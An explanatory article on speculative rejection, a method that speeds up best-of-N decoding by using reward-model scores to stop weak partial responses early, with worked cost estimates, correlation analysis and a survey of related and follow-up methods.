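# Speculative rejection for faster best-of-N decoding

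## What is speculative rejection, and how does it work?

Speculative rejection is an algorithm that improves a language model's answers without retraining it. It starts many responses to one prompt, stops most of them partway because a scoring model rates them poorly, and returns the best of those that finish. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS as a less compute-intensive substitute for best-of-N sampling, an older method that finishes every response before choosing among them. Zhang, Haider and colleagues (2024) had presented a first version earlier that year, in *Accelerating Best-of-N via Speculative Rejection*, at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

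### Best-of-N and its cost

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt X and the first k tokens of a response Y, the model p assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random:

$$Y^{k+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid X, Y^{\le k})$$

The model adds the new token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a special token that marks the end. Because it draws tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to different responses, some better than others.

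A reward model is a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, s(X, Y), meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. Scores vary widely between prompts and between reward models, so a score of 3 means little on its own. Scores from the same model are useful for ranking responses to the same prompt.

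Best-of-N combines the two models in the most direct way possible. It samples N complete responses independently, scores them all, and returns the winner:

$$Y_{\text{best-of-}N} = \underset{Y \in \{Y_1, \dots, Y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; s(X, Y), \qquad Y_1, \dots, Y_N \sim p(\cdot \mid X)$$

Best-of-N leaves the language model's weights unchanged, unlike training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which change the weights so that every later response is closer to what people prefer. Best-of-N has only one setting, N.

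Practical values of N run from 4 to 128, according to Sun and colleagues, but best-of-N may need an N between 1,000 and 60,000 to match the best training methods. A graphics processor (GPU) can write many responses side by side, so the wait hardly grows with N as long as all the responses fit in its memory. On one Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, the largest batch that Sun and colleagues could finish was 120 responses. At that rate, best-of-3,840 needs 32 GPUs and best-of-60,000 needs 500, all for a single prompt. One GPU could work through the batches in turn, but the wait would grow with the number of batches.

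### Why memory sits idle

Most of the memory that grows with N goes to the KV cache, which holds two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token. To choose the next token, the model uses these numbers to compare the current position with every earlier token. The software keeps them in GPU memory to avoid recomputing them at every step. Each token of each response adds an entry of the same size.

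The entries take up a lot of memory. Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model used in the experiments, has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the keys and values take about 131 kilobytes per token. A response of 2,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of a gigabyte, and 120 such responses take about 31 gigabytes. The same card also has to hold the weights of the language model and the reward model.

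Best-of-N must reserve enough memory for the end of the run, when every response is at its longest. If 120 responses just fit at full length, they fill only a thirty-second of the reserved memory when they are a thirty-second of the way through. With responses of equal length, half the reserved memory is empty on average over the run. The GPU's arithmetic units also have spare capacity. With a small batch, most of each step is spent moving weights and cache entries out of memory, so adding more responses lengthens the step less than one might expect.

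A GPU with room to finish only 120 responses can begin thousands, so the method needs a way to choose which ones to drop.

### Judging a response by its opening

Speculative rejection uses a reward model to score responses well before they are complete, and stops generating some of them based on those scores. Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a prompt asking how best to hack into someone's bank account and steal money. One response opens with "Never, ever do this" and explains that hacking is illegal. Another opens with "Hackers usually begin the process by identifying". They scored both at a decision token, the position in the text at which the algorithm computes scores and stops some of the responses. The score of the unfinished text is the partial reward, and the score of the completed response is the final reward.

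| Opening of the response | Partial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Never, ever do this" | 2.92 | 8.19 |
| "Hackers usually begin the process by identifying" | −1.88 | −0.50 |

The two responses rank in the same order at the decision token as at the end, so stopping the second one early would have freed its share of the cache without changing which response was selected. But this is one hand-picked pair, and a clear refusal is about the easiest thing to recognise from a first sentence. Developers normally train reward models on complete responses, and a response can change direction later. Partial and final rewards correlate across larger samples, but not perfectly.

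### The algorithm step by step

The user supplies a language model, a reward model, a prompt and a rejection rate α between 0 and 1.

1. Choose the initial batch size, b_init, from the GPU's memory and the length of the prompt. It is far larger than the number of responses that could ever finish on that GPU.
2. Generate all the responses in parallel until the memory is nearly full. The position reached at that point is the decision token, τ.
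3. Score every unfinished response with the reward model.
4. Set a cutoff at the α-quantile of those partial rewards, so that a fraction α of the scores lies below it:

$$r_{\text{cut}} = q_\alpha\left(\{\, s(Y_k^{\le \tau_k}) : k = 1, \dots, b \,\}\right)$$

Here b is the number of responses in the current batch, and τ_k is the smaller of τ and the full length of response k.

5. Stop every response that scores below the cutoff and free its memory. The survivors carry on from where they were.
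6. Go back to step 2 with the smaller batch. When nothing is left running, return the finished response with the highest final reward.

The decision tokens fall wherever memory runs out, so nobody picks them by hand. In the experiments, the software calculated in advance how many more tokens would fit and reserved that much cache.

The ideal cutoff would be the partial reward of the response that will eventually win, because stopping every response below it could never remove the winner. That value differs from prompt to prompt and is unknown until the run is over, so speculative rejection uses a quantile of the partial rewards, which can be computed during the run. Sun and colleagues compare their method to pruning in chess programs, where the alpha-beta algorithm skips a line of play once upper and lower bounds on its value show that it cannot affect the choice of move. Speculative rejection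 has no such bounds, so it can discard the response that best-of-N would have returned.

The initial batch size, b_init, limits how good the result can be. Speculative rejection returns one of the b_init responses it started, so it can at most equal the result of finishing all of them and taking the best, which is best-of-N with N = b_init. The paper gives 5,000 as an example of b_init. The code that Sun and colleagues released with it estimates a batch size from the length of the prompt, doubles the estimate, and limits the result to 1,000, which takes effect for prompts shorter than about 120 tokens. The code also shrinks the batch, 10% at a time, until there is room for at least 8 new tokens per response. With the 1,000 limit, a single run cannot on average beat best-of-1,000 drawn from the same distribution.

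### Responses that finish early

Some responses reach their end token before the memory fills. Their partial reward is also their final reward, because the reward model has already scored the whole text. They stay in the pool until the final comparison.

In the released code, finished responses also stay in the ranking, and α applies to finished and running responses together. Suppose 1,000 responses are in the ranking, 400 of them finished, and α is 0.5. The code keeps the top 500. If all 400 finished responses are among them, only 100 of the 600 running responses continue. The running batch can therefore shrink by a much larger fraction than α.

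The ranking may also be biased, because it compares final rewards for complete texts with partial rewards for incomplete ones. In the bank-account example, both scores rose on completion, one by 5.27 and the other by 1.38. If scores usually rise like that, a short finished answer has an advantage over a longer, unfinished one that would have ended up just as good. Sun and colleagues do not measure this, so it is unclear whether it matters much.

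### An idealised count of the tokens

An idealised calculation shows where the saving comes from. Suppose every response has the same full length L, memory holds exactly 120 responses of that length, and the algorithm starts 3,840 responses with α = 0.5.

The memory can hold 120L tokens, so 3,840 responses fill it when each is L/32 long. The algorithm then stops half of them. The remaining 1,920 fill the memory again at L/16, the next 960 at L/8, then 480 at L/4 and 240 at L/2. The last cut leaves 120 responses, which just fit at the full length L and run to the end.

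The first stage generates 3,840 × L/32 = 120L tokens. Each of the five later stages starts with the memory half full and fills the other half, which adds 60L. The total is

$$120L + 5 \times 60L = 420L$$

Full best-of-3,840 generates 3,840L tokens, about 9 times as many.

The ideal gap is wider in GPU time. Best-of-3,840 uses 32 GPUs for L steps, while speculative rejection uses one GPU for the same number of steps. If a step takes the same time however many responses it processes, which is only roughly true, best-of-3,840 uses 32 times as much GPU time. This factor exceeds 9 because best-of-N leaves capacity unused on each of its 32 GPUs. Sun and colleagues report measured savings of 16 to 32 times.

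The example leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Responses end at different lengths. Early endings make both methods cheaper, and if most responses finish before the memory fills there is little left to reject.
- The prompt takes up cache space as well. With L at 2,048 tokens, L/32 is only 64 tokens, so a 64-token prompt would use up the entire initial allowance before a single new token appeared, unless all the responses shared one copy of it.
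- Scoring costs time. Every cut happens with the memory full, so the reward model reads 120L tokens at each of the five cuts and another 120L at the end. It reads a text in parallel, which is much faster than writing it token by token, but it isn't free.

And a count of tokens says nothing about whether the best of the 3,840 is among the 120 that finish.

### What the rejection rate changes

The table shows rounded results for different values of α in the same idealised setting, with 3,840 starts and room for 120 full-length responses.

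| α | Cuts | Responses that finish | Tokens generated | Tokens the reward model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 119 | 515L | 4,080L |
| 0.5 | 5 | 120 | 420L | 720L |
| 0.9 | 2 | 38 | 254L | 278L |

With a rejection rate of α = 0.9, the first cut removes 3,456 of the 3,840 responses after the reward model has scored only the first 1/32 of each. With α = 0.1, the same cut removes 384, and the rest are scored again when they are longer. This fits Sun and colleagues' observation that lower rates gave higher final rewards but took slightly longer. They attribute the extra time to scoring and to the larger batches. In the idealised count, scoring increases far more than generation. At α = 0.1, the reward model processes more tokens than it would for full best-of-3,840, while generation grows by less than a quarter compared with α = 0.5.

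When α = 0, the cutoff is the lowest score in the batch, so no response falls below it and all of them run to the end. Ordinary best-of-N is the special case of speculative rejection where α = 0 and b_init = N. The memory constraint returns in this case because all N responses must fit at full length.

### Speculative decoding and beam search

Speculative rejection is easy to confuse with speculative decoding, a well-known way to speed up a single response. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) borrowed the word "speculative" from processor design, where speculative execution means doing work before knowing whether it will be needed. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the target model gives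 it p, the procedure accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, p − q) and discards the rest of the draft.

This rule reproduces the target model's distribution exactly. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B, and the draft model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the target model gives them 60% and 40%. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time, and the rule accepts it with probability 60/80, so A comes out 60% of the time. The rejected 20% all become B, because B is the only token with a lower probability under the draft model than under the target model. The draft model also proposes B directly 20% of the time, so B comes out 40% of the time in total. Leviathan and colleagues used this method to make an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarisation model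 two to three times faster without changing its outputs. However, *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a widely used shortcut that redraws from the target distribution after a rejection, which makes the result approximate.

Unlike speculative decoding, speculative rejection discards whole responses because they score badly, and it is meant to shift the distribution of what the user sees towards high rewards, just as best-of-N does. Sun and colleagues point out that speculative rejection and speculative decoding can work together, with speculative decoding generating the tokens in each response. It is less clear whether the gains would multiply, because speculative decoding relies on spare arithmetic capacity, and speculative rejection uses up some of that capacity by running very large batches.

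Beam search is more similar to speculative rejection. It also keeps a limited set of promising partial texts and drops the others, but it extends each partial text in several ways and keeps the best extensions, so many texts in the set can share the same strong opening. Speculative rejection never branches. It starts all its candidates at once, as independent samples from the model, and only removes candidates after that. Sun and colleagues argue that this suits the hardware better, because the KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and the computation needed to run the reward model grows with the square of the length, so holding many candidates takes the least memory and computation while they are short. The drawback is that a promising opening gets only one continuation, and if that continuation goes wrong, the algorithm can't try another.

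## When do scores of unfinished text predict final scores well enough?

Partial rewards can be inaccurate and still be useful for speculative rejection, as long as the response that would get the highest final score survives every cut.

Sun and colleagues used the reward model Mistral-7B-RM to score 1,000 responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated for one prompt. They scored each response at token 256 and again at the end, and found a substantial correlation between the two scores. The response with the highest final score had scored 2.92 at token 256. Stopping every response below 2.92 at that point would have kept this response and, by their estimate, saved 85.5% of the tokens.

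This is the ideal cutoff, which nobody can know until all 1,000 responses are complete. The 85.5% saving also looks high. If all 1,000 responses reached token 256, they would have to average at least 1,766 tokens to save that much. Sun and colleagues note elsewhere that this model writes shorter responses than the base models they tested. The researchers may have counted only the tokens after the cut.

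They then compared partial and final rewards on 100 random prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of test instructions, using two measures for each prompt. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Kendall's tau looks only at the order of the scores. For partial rewards X and final rewards Y of N responses, it is

$$R_{\text{Kendall}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sgn}(X_i - X_j)\,\text{sgn}(Y_i - Y_j)$$

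Each pair of responses adds 1 if the two scores put the pair in the same order and −1 if the orders differ. Sun and colleagues plot both measures and describe the correlation as positive, but they don't report averages or the token at which they took the partial rewards.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports correlations for a similar setup, with Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller reward model based on DeBERTa, on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Pearson's correlation between partial and final rewards was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau rose from 0.42 to 0.84, so the partial rewards ordered about 71% of pairs correctly after the first block and 92% after the third.

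### How much correlation is enough?

A correlation of 0.5 sounds weak, but it is enough for a gentle cut. A simple calculation, which is not in Sun and colleagues' paper, shows why. Suppose that partial and final rewards for one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and rescale both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 final rewards then lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. A response with that final reward has a partial reward that is normally distributed with mean 3.24ρ and variance 1 − ρ². Its chance of surviving a cutoff at c is therefore

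$$P(\text{winner survives}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{3.24\rho - c}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Stopping half the responses puts c at 0, and keeping only the top eighth puts it at 1.15.

| Correlation ρ | Winner survives if half remain | Winner survives if an eighth remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
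| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

The best of 1,000 candidates has a final score so far above average that even a weak correlation between partial and final scores usually keeps its partial score above the median. The best candidate in a smaller pool is more likely to be cut. The best of 8 is only about 1.42 standard deviations above average, and at ρ = 0.5 it survives a halving about 80% of the time. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) reports similar survival rates for image generators, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. The eventual best image survived 80% of the time when the method cut 8 candidates to 4 a quarter of the way through, and 90% of the time when it cut 4 to 2 at the halfway point.

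Rejecting the best response early may not lower the final reward much. In the normal model, the second-best of 1,000 responses is only about 0.3 standard deviations behind the best, and it is often kept when the best is rejected. At ρ = 0.5, keeping the top eighth by partial score lowers the selected response's final reward by roughly 0.1 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.65 for keeping a random eighth.

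Partial scores may identify the best responses less reliably with real rewards than in this model. For the bank-account prompt, some responses refuse and others help the would-be thief. A reward model that only separates those two groups early on would produce a high correlation between partial and final scores across all the responses, but its partial scores could be useless for finding the best refusal. Speculative rejection also makes several cuts, and the first, which usually removes the most responses, is based on the least text.

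### Can an ordinary reward model judge unfinished text?

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, object that the usual training of reward models gives no reason to trust partial rewards at all. For a preferred response Y_w and a rejected one Y_l, both complete, training a reward model r usually means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(X, Y_w) - r(X, Y_l)\big)\right]$$

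Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss uses only the scores of complete responses, so two reward models can have the same loss but score every unfinished response differently. Rashid and colleagues prove that a model trained this way may assign arbitrary values to partial text. Their example is a model that gives 0 to every unfinished response and the right score to every complete one. Speculative rejection could not use such a model to choose between unfinished responses.

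The proof shows only that training doesn't rule this model out, not that training produces it. A real reward model applies the same weights to every text it scores, and the first paragraph of a good answer often resembles a short complete answer. Some of what the model learned from complete responses therefore probably carries over to unfinished ones, and the correlations above suggest that it is often a fair amount.

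Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) got a much worse result in *TreeBoN*. They took responses of up to 192 tokens to one AlpacaFarm prompt, scored the first third of each with an older 7-billion-parameter reward model, and found "barely any correlation" with the final reward. Cutting at the end of a complete thought instead of at a third helped only slightly. They concluded that the assumption behind speculative rejection does not hold.

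They also tracked a different reward model's scores sentence by sentence. In an answer about estimating variance, the score fell by 6.13 after a sentence announcing a formula, then rose by 4.68 over the next two sentences, which gave the formula and began to explain its symbols. Cutting responses right after the announcement could have removed this one just before its score rose.

The two groups' findings don't necessarily conflict, because they tested different things:

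| | Sun and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Mistral-7B-RM | llama-7b-rm |
| Partial text | 256 tokens in the detailed example | at most 64 tokens |
| Prompts | one in detail, 100 in the appendix | one |
| Result | substantial correlation | barely any correlation |

One prompt is too little to show that the assumption fails in general, and the newer reward model may just be better at scoring openings. But 64 tokens is a realistic point for a first cut, because memory first fills up at that length in the idealised run with 3,840 responses of 2,048 tokens each. Sun and colleagues' detailed example is at token 256, so it doesn't show how reliable a cut at token 64 would be.

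TreeBoN itself replaces the reward model's partial scores with scores from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO-trained model π* tends to give tokens that people prefer a higher probability than the original model π does. Qiu and colleagues add up the logarithms of those ratios and give the earliest tokens the most weight:

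$$r_{\text{partial}} = \sum_{k} w_k \log \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}, \qquad w_k \approx \frac{1}{k}$$

TreeBoN uses these scores to prune partial responses and then branches the survivors into several continuations. With GPT-4 as the judge, it beat ordinary best-of-128 in 64% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 62% at 384. The same tree with an ordinary reward model won only 51% and 52%. At 192 tokens, TreeBoN's advantage may come from GPT-4 tending to pick responses with high DPO scores, because ranking complete responses by their unweighted DPO scores, with no pruning, won 65%. The 384-token result is stronger evidence against ordinary partial rewards, since the version without pruning won only 51% there. At 768 tokens, TreeBoN's win rate fell to 51%.

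Qiu and colleagues also compared the early version of speculative rejection with best-of-N at about the same number of generated tokens, and the two roughly tied, at 50% and 49%. The test was almost certain to produce a near tie, because it compared 19 responses, some of them rejected early, with 16 complete ones. Even perfect pruning would only have turned best-of-16 into best-of-19.

### Early scores in mathematical reasoning

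Partial scores are more likely to be reliable in mathematics, because developers have trained process reward models to score the intermediate steps of a solution. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) used such models even earlier, partway through a step. Their system generates the first τ tokens of a step for many candidates, drops the low scorers, finishes the step for the rest, and then branches each into several continuations.

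They explain why this could work with a toy model. Suppose that each token adds an independent random amount to the score, with the same distribution throughout. The score after τ of L tokens then shares exactly τ of its L random terms with the final score, and the correlation between the two is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\tau / L}$$

A correlation of 0.8 would therefore require 64% of the text. At the first cut in the idealised run, made at 1/32 of the full length, the formula gives a correlation of only 0.18. The best of 3,840 responses, about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, would then survive that cut about 74% of the time. The correlation can be higher for real responses, because the formula leaves out lasting differences in quality between candidates. If some candidates are better throughout, their openings already reflect part of that difference.

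Scores of unfinished text correlated strongly with scores at the end of the current reasoning step, at 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. If the square-root formula holds, these correlations correspond to steps of roughly 50 to 80 tokens, so 32 tokens were already a large part of a step. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that 32 tokens can predict the score of a response several hundred tokens long.

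Cheshmi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance of discarding the best of N candidates:

$$P(\text{best discarded}) \le (N-1)\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)$$

Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between the best candidate and any other, and σ measures the noise. With N = 1,000, the right-hand side falls below 1 only when Δ exceeds about 5.3σ, so the bound is uninformative for smaller gaps. It is also very conservative, because it counts every case where at least one other candidate has a higher partial score than the best one, while a halving removes the best candidate only when about half of the candidates score higher.

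The proof assumes that the candidate with the best final score already has the highest expected partial score. This is a strong assumption for best-of-N, where the responses are independent samples from one model and the winner may score highest because of text generated after the cut. Cheshmi and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail on tasks where quality becomes apparent late, such as creative writing or code that requires backtracking.

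They report 1.4 to 9 times less computation with no loss of accuracy, but their detailed results are more mixed. With 64 candidates and a small process reward model, rejection after 128 tokens lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on SAT mathematics questions from 45.6% to 39.5%. With 4 candidates and a larger process reward model, rejection after 32 tokens lowered its accuracy from 37.1% to 30.8%. Qwen2.5-3B often improved with rejection. For example, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark with 64 candidates rose from 58.8% to 66.1%, while using 2.7 times less computation. The effect depends heavily on the language model, and waiting for more tokens doesn't always make rejection safer.

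Long chains of reasoning are a stricter test because the opening is a tiny part of the whole. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 openings of 512 tokens per question, kept the 16 that a process reward model scored highest, and finished only those. On one set of competition problems, a small DeepSeek model's complete solutions averaged about 12,000 tokens, so the selection was based on roughly 4% of the text. Across four models and four benchmarks, the method used less than 30% of the tokens needed to finish all 64, and each model's average accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the full result. Openings of 256 tokens did worse, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge.

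Liao and colleagues also tested how much the opening matters by making a model answer right after its first line of reasoning and comparing that answer with its final one. The correctness of the two answers correlated at 0.60, and final accuracy was 40 percentage points lower when the first answer was wrong.

This is encouraging, but Liao and colleagues picked the final answer by majority vote. A vote can still work even if pruning removes the best solution, as long as enough of the remaining 16 agree on the right answer. Best-of-N returns a single response, so pruning has to keep the best one or one nearly as good.

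### Predicting the ending

Sun and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary reward model with a value function, which predicts the expected final reward of an unfinished response:

$$V(X, Y^{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[s(X, Y) \mid X, Y^{\le t}\right]$$

The expectation covers all the ways the language model might continue. Sun and colleagues write that their "main result" establishes that using a value function would lead to an optimal speedup. But the published paper has no such theorem, and they stated in the conference's checklist that it includes no theoretical results. The sentence may be left over from an earlier draft. They did not test value functions either, so the paper offers no support for the claim.

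There is still a good reason to expect value functions to help. They train on unfinished text, which deals with Rashid and colleagues' objection, and no other score based on the same prefix can have a higher correlation with the final reward than a perfect value function. That correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(s)}}$$

with both variances taken over responses to the same prompt. If most of the variation in final rewards comes from choices the model has yet to make, even a perfect value function will have a low correlation. It can correct a bad reading of the opening, but it can't predict what is still random.

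Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Knowing When to Quit* that a useful value function can require little computation. They generated complete solutions, recorded whether each was correct, and trained a small network to predict that outcome from the language model's internal activations at every token. Their method stops a response as soon as its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. On difficult competition problems, the language model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the method stopped 90% of the responses early, 64% of the remaining responses were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative that decided at a fixed point in the response.

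Davidov and colleagues prove that this rule does at least as well as finishing every response, provided the value function is perfect and giving up is assigned a fixed value. Deciding at a later fixed point can still work better than this rule if responses that look bad early often recover. Davidov and colleagues' accuracy figures also don't transfer directly to speculative rejection, because part of the gain can come from recognising hard questions, which doesn't help choose between responses to the same question.

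Ranking prefixes by expected reward can also reject the one that leads to the best response. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example with two prefixes, one that always leads to a reward of 4 and another that leads to 6 or −6 with equal probability, for an expected reward of 0. A value function ranks the first higher, although only the second can produce the best response. They propose scoring each prefix by the highest reward it can lead to instead.

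For speculative rejection, the better choice depends on how many responses survive. If only one can finish, the safe prefix is better, because it scores 4 and the risky one averages 0. If ten can finish, ten independent risky responses have a 99.9% chance of including at least one 6, while ten safe ones never score above 4. The right score for a prefix is the probability that its response will finish above the score needed to win. This differs from the score of its best possible ending, because each survivor gets only one continuation, and a one-in-a-million chance of a brilliant ending adds very little to that probability. Ranking by the mean gives the same order when all the endings are equally uncertain, as in the normal model above. It also works when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because the mean is then the probability of success.

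## How much compute does it save in practice?

Using Llama-3-8B and the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, Sun and colleagues found that speculative rejection on one GPU reached rewards that best-of-N would need between 16 and 32 GPUs to match. The saving varied with the models, and it depends a lot on what one measures.

### The 2024 experiments

Sun and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, on AlpacaFarm prompts with several reward models. They always ran speculative rejection on a single H100. They ran best-of-N first with N = 120, the most that one H100 could finish, then doubled N five times to 3,840, which corresponds to 32 GPUs. For the largest values of N, they ran 8 GPUs several times with different random seeds and kept the highest score.

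They measured cost as GPU time T, the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs, and reported it in two ways:

$$\text{Relative GPU compute} = \frac{T}{T_{\text{best-of-120}}}, \qquad \text{Speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{best-of-3,840}}}{T}$$

Rewards have different scales for different prompts, so they also defined an improvement score. If Z₁ to Z₁₂₀ are the responses from best-of-120 and Y is the response from speculative rejection, the score is

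$$\left(1 - \frac{\max_k s(Z_k) - s(Y)}{\max_k s(Z_k) - \min_k s(Z_k)}\right) \times 100$$

An improvement score of 100 means the same reward as best-of-120. If the rewards of the 120 responses ranged from −2 to 8 and speculative rejection returned a response with a reward of 8.5, the improvement score would be 105.

A small gain in reward can look like a large saving in GPUs, because large differences in GPU time correspond to small differences in this score. If rewards follow a normal distribution, best-of-3,840 beats best-of-120 by only about one standard deviation, which gives an improvement score of roughly 120. The last doubling, from 16 GPUs to 32, adds about 4 points.

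### GPUs, tokens and operations

The abstract of the 2024 paper describes speculative rejection as 16 to 32 times more computationally efficient. This figure compares the number of GPUs needed for a similar latency (the time a user waits), not the number of tokens generated. In the idealised run with 3,840 starts, GPU time fell by a factor of 32, but generated tokens fell by a factor of only 9.

The saving in arithmetic is even smaller. If the reward model is as large as the language model, scoring a token takes about as many operations as generating one. The idealised run generates 420L tokens and scores 720L, while best-of-3,840 generates 3,840L tokens and scores them all, so speculative rejection needs about 7 times fewer operations. The rest of the 32-fold saving comes from using capacity that best-of-N leaves idle.

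Speculative rejection saves less when responses are short, because they leave less memory idle. If every response ended at a quarter of the length the software allowed for, ordinary best-of-N could fit 480 responses on the GPU instead of 120, and the ideal saving over best-of-3,840 would fall from 32 times to 8. Sun and colleagues saw less improvement with Llama-3-8B-Instruct than with the two base models, and they attribute this to its shorter responses, which led to fewer rejection rounds.

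### Maximising probability instead of reward

Sun and colleagues also tested an objective that needs no reward model. They scored each response by the average log-probability that the language model gave its tokens:

$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{\text{len}(Y)} \ln p(Y \mid X)$$

The results are given as perplexity, exp(−s), so lower is better. A perplexity of 1.3 means that the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities is about 77%. The speedups below are relative to best-of-3,840, and speculative rejection used α = 0.5.

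| Language model | Perplexity, speculative rejection | Perplexity, best-of-3,840 | Speedup, speculative rejection | Speedup, best-of-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.476 | 1.488 | 76.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.299 | 1.288 | 30.6 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.887 | 2.318 | 12.1 | 29.5 |

For Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection nearly matched best-of-3,840 and used only about 4% more GPU time than best-of-120. Its perplexity was slightly higher than best-of-N's here, although Sun and colleagues describe it as consistently lower. For the Instruct model, speculative rejection took about 2.4 times as much GPU time as best-of-120.

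This objective suits the method well because the partial and final scores are related by construction. The partial score is an average over the tokens so far, and those tokens also count towards the final average. The test shows that speculative rejection can maximise something other than a reward model's score, but it doesn't show that the responses were good, because very probable text is often repetitive.

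Speculative rejection's perplexity with the Instruct model is suspiciously low. On average, the method can't beat best-of-N with N equal to its initial batch size. Raising N from 120 to 3,840 lowered best-of-N's perplexity by 0.57. At that rate, lowering it by another 0.43 to match speculative rejection would take almost four more doublings, or about 50,000 responses. That is ten times the initial batch size the paper gives as an example. Perhaps the two programs used different sampling settings or length limits, which would make the comparison slightly unfair.

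In the main reward result, speculative rejection beats best-of-1,920. A run that does this must start more than 1,920 responses, but the released code starts at most 1,000. The experiments may have used a higher limit.

### How strong was the baseline?

Sun and colleagues wrote their own inference engine for speculative rejection but ran best-of-N with the standard generate() function in Hugging Face's Transformers library, so some of the measured speedup comes from better software. This is clearest with Mistral-7B. Speculative rejection took less than half the GPU time of best-of-120, although it started with a far larger batch on the same kind of GPU. Sun and colleagues partly attribute this result to the library's inefficient handling of grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share the same keys and values.

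A better baseline would also use memory more fully. Serving software can start a new response whenever an old one finishes, so the running responses are at different stages and average half the full length. Memory for 120 complete responses can then hold about 240 running ones. In the idealised setting, this alone would cut the advantage over best-of-3,840 from 32 times to 16. A busy server could also fill idle memory with other users' requests, so the published figures are more relevant to someone running one prompt at a time on their own GPU.

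The paper has no error bars because of the cost of the experiments. Sun and colleagues state in the conference checklist that they averaged over 100 randomly sampled prompts for each pair of models, and they argue that the speedups are large enough to be significant anyway. Their argument is reasonable for the claim that the method saves compute. In the normal model, random variation between runs on the same 100 prompts would rarely change the estimated number of GPUs by more than about 40%. The software and sampling settings are a bigger worry, since a systematic difference of 0.2 standard deviations in reward would double the estimate.

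The language models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 140 gigabytes for its weights alone, so it wouldn't fit on one H100. Speculative rejection can still work with larger models across several GPUs, but these experiments don't show how much compute it would save.

### Rewriting instead of rejecting

Like TreeBoN and the early-rejection methods for mathematics, later work has changed what happens to weak candidates. Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, object that speculative rejection permanently discards good openings along with bad endings. Their method ranks the candidates by reward, keeps roughly the top half, and drops roughly the bottom 30%. For each candidate in between, it finds the first checkpoint after which the reward falls, keeps the text up to that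 point, and rewrites the rest with more random sampling. It keeps the new version only if it ranks high enough.

Pu and colleagues compared this with speculative rejection and best-of-N on mathematics (MATH500), science questions (GPQA Diamond), questions that combine several documents (HotpotQA) and general instructions (AlpacaEval). They report that it beat speculative rejection when the budget was small, and matched best-of-N's accuracy with far fewer tokens. On MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it had these results:

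| Candidates | Accuracy | Tokens generated | Total time | Time in the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.4% | 2,166 | 7.2 s | 1.3 s |
| 50 | 61.1% | 10,927 | 18.1 s | 7.0 s |
| 100 | 64.0% | 21,840 | 29.8 s | 13.5 s |

With 100 candidates, scoring took almost half the time. Pu and colleagues plot accuracy against generated tokens, which leaves this cost out.

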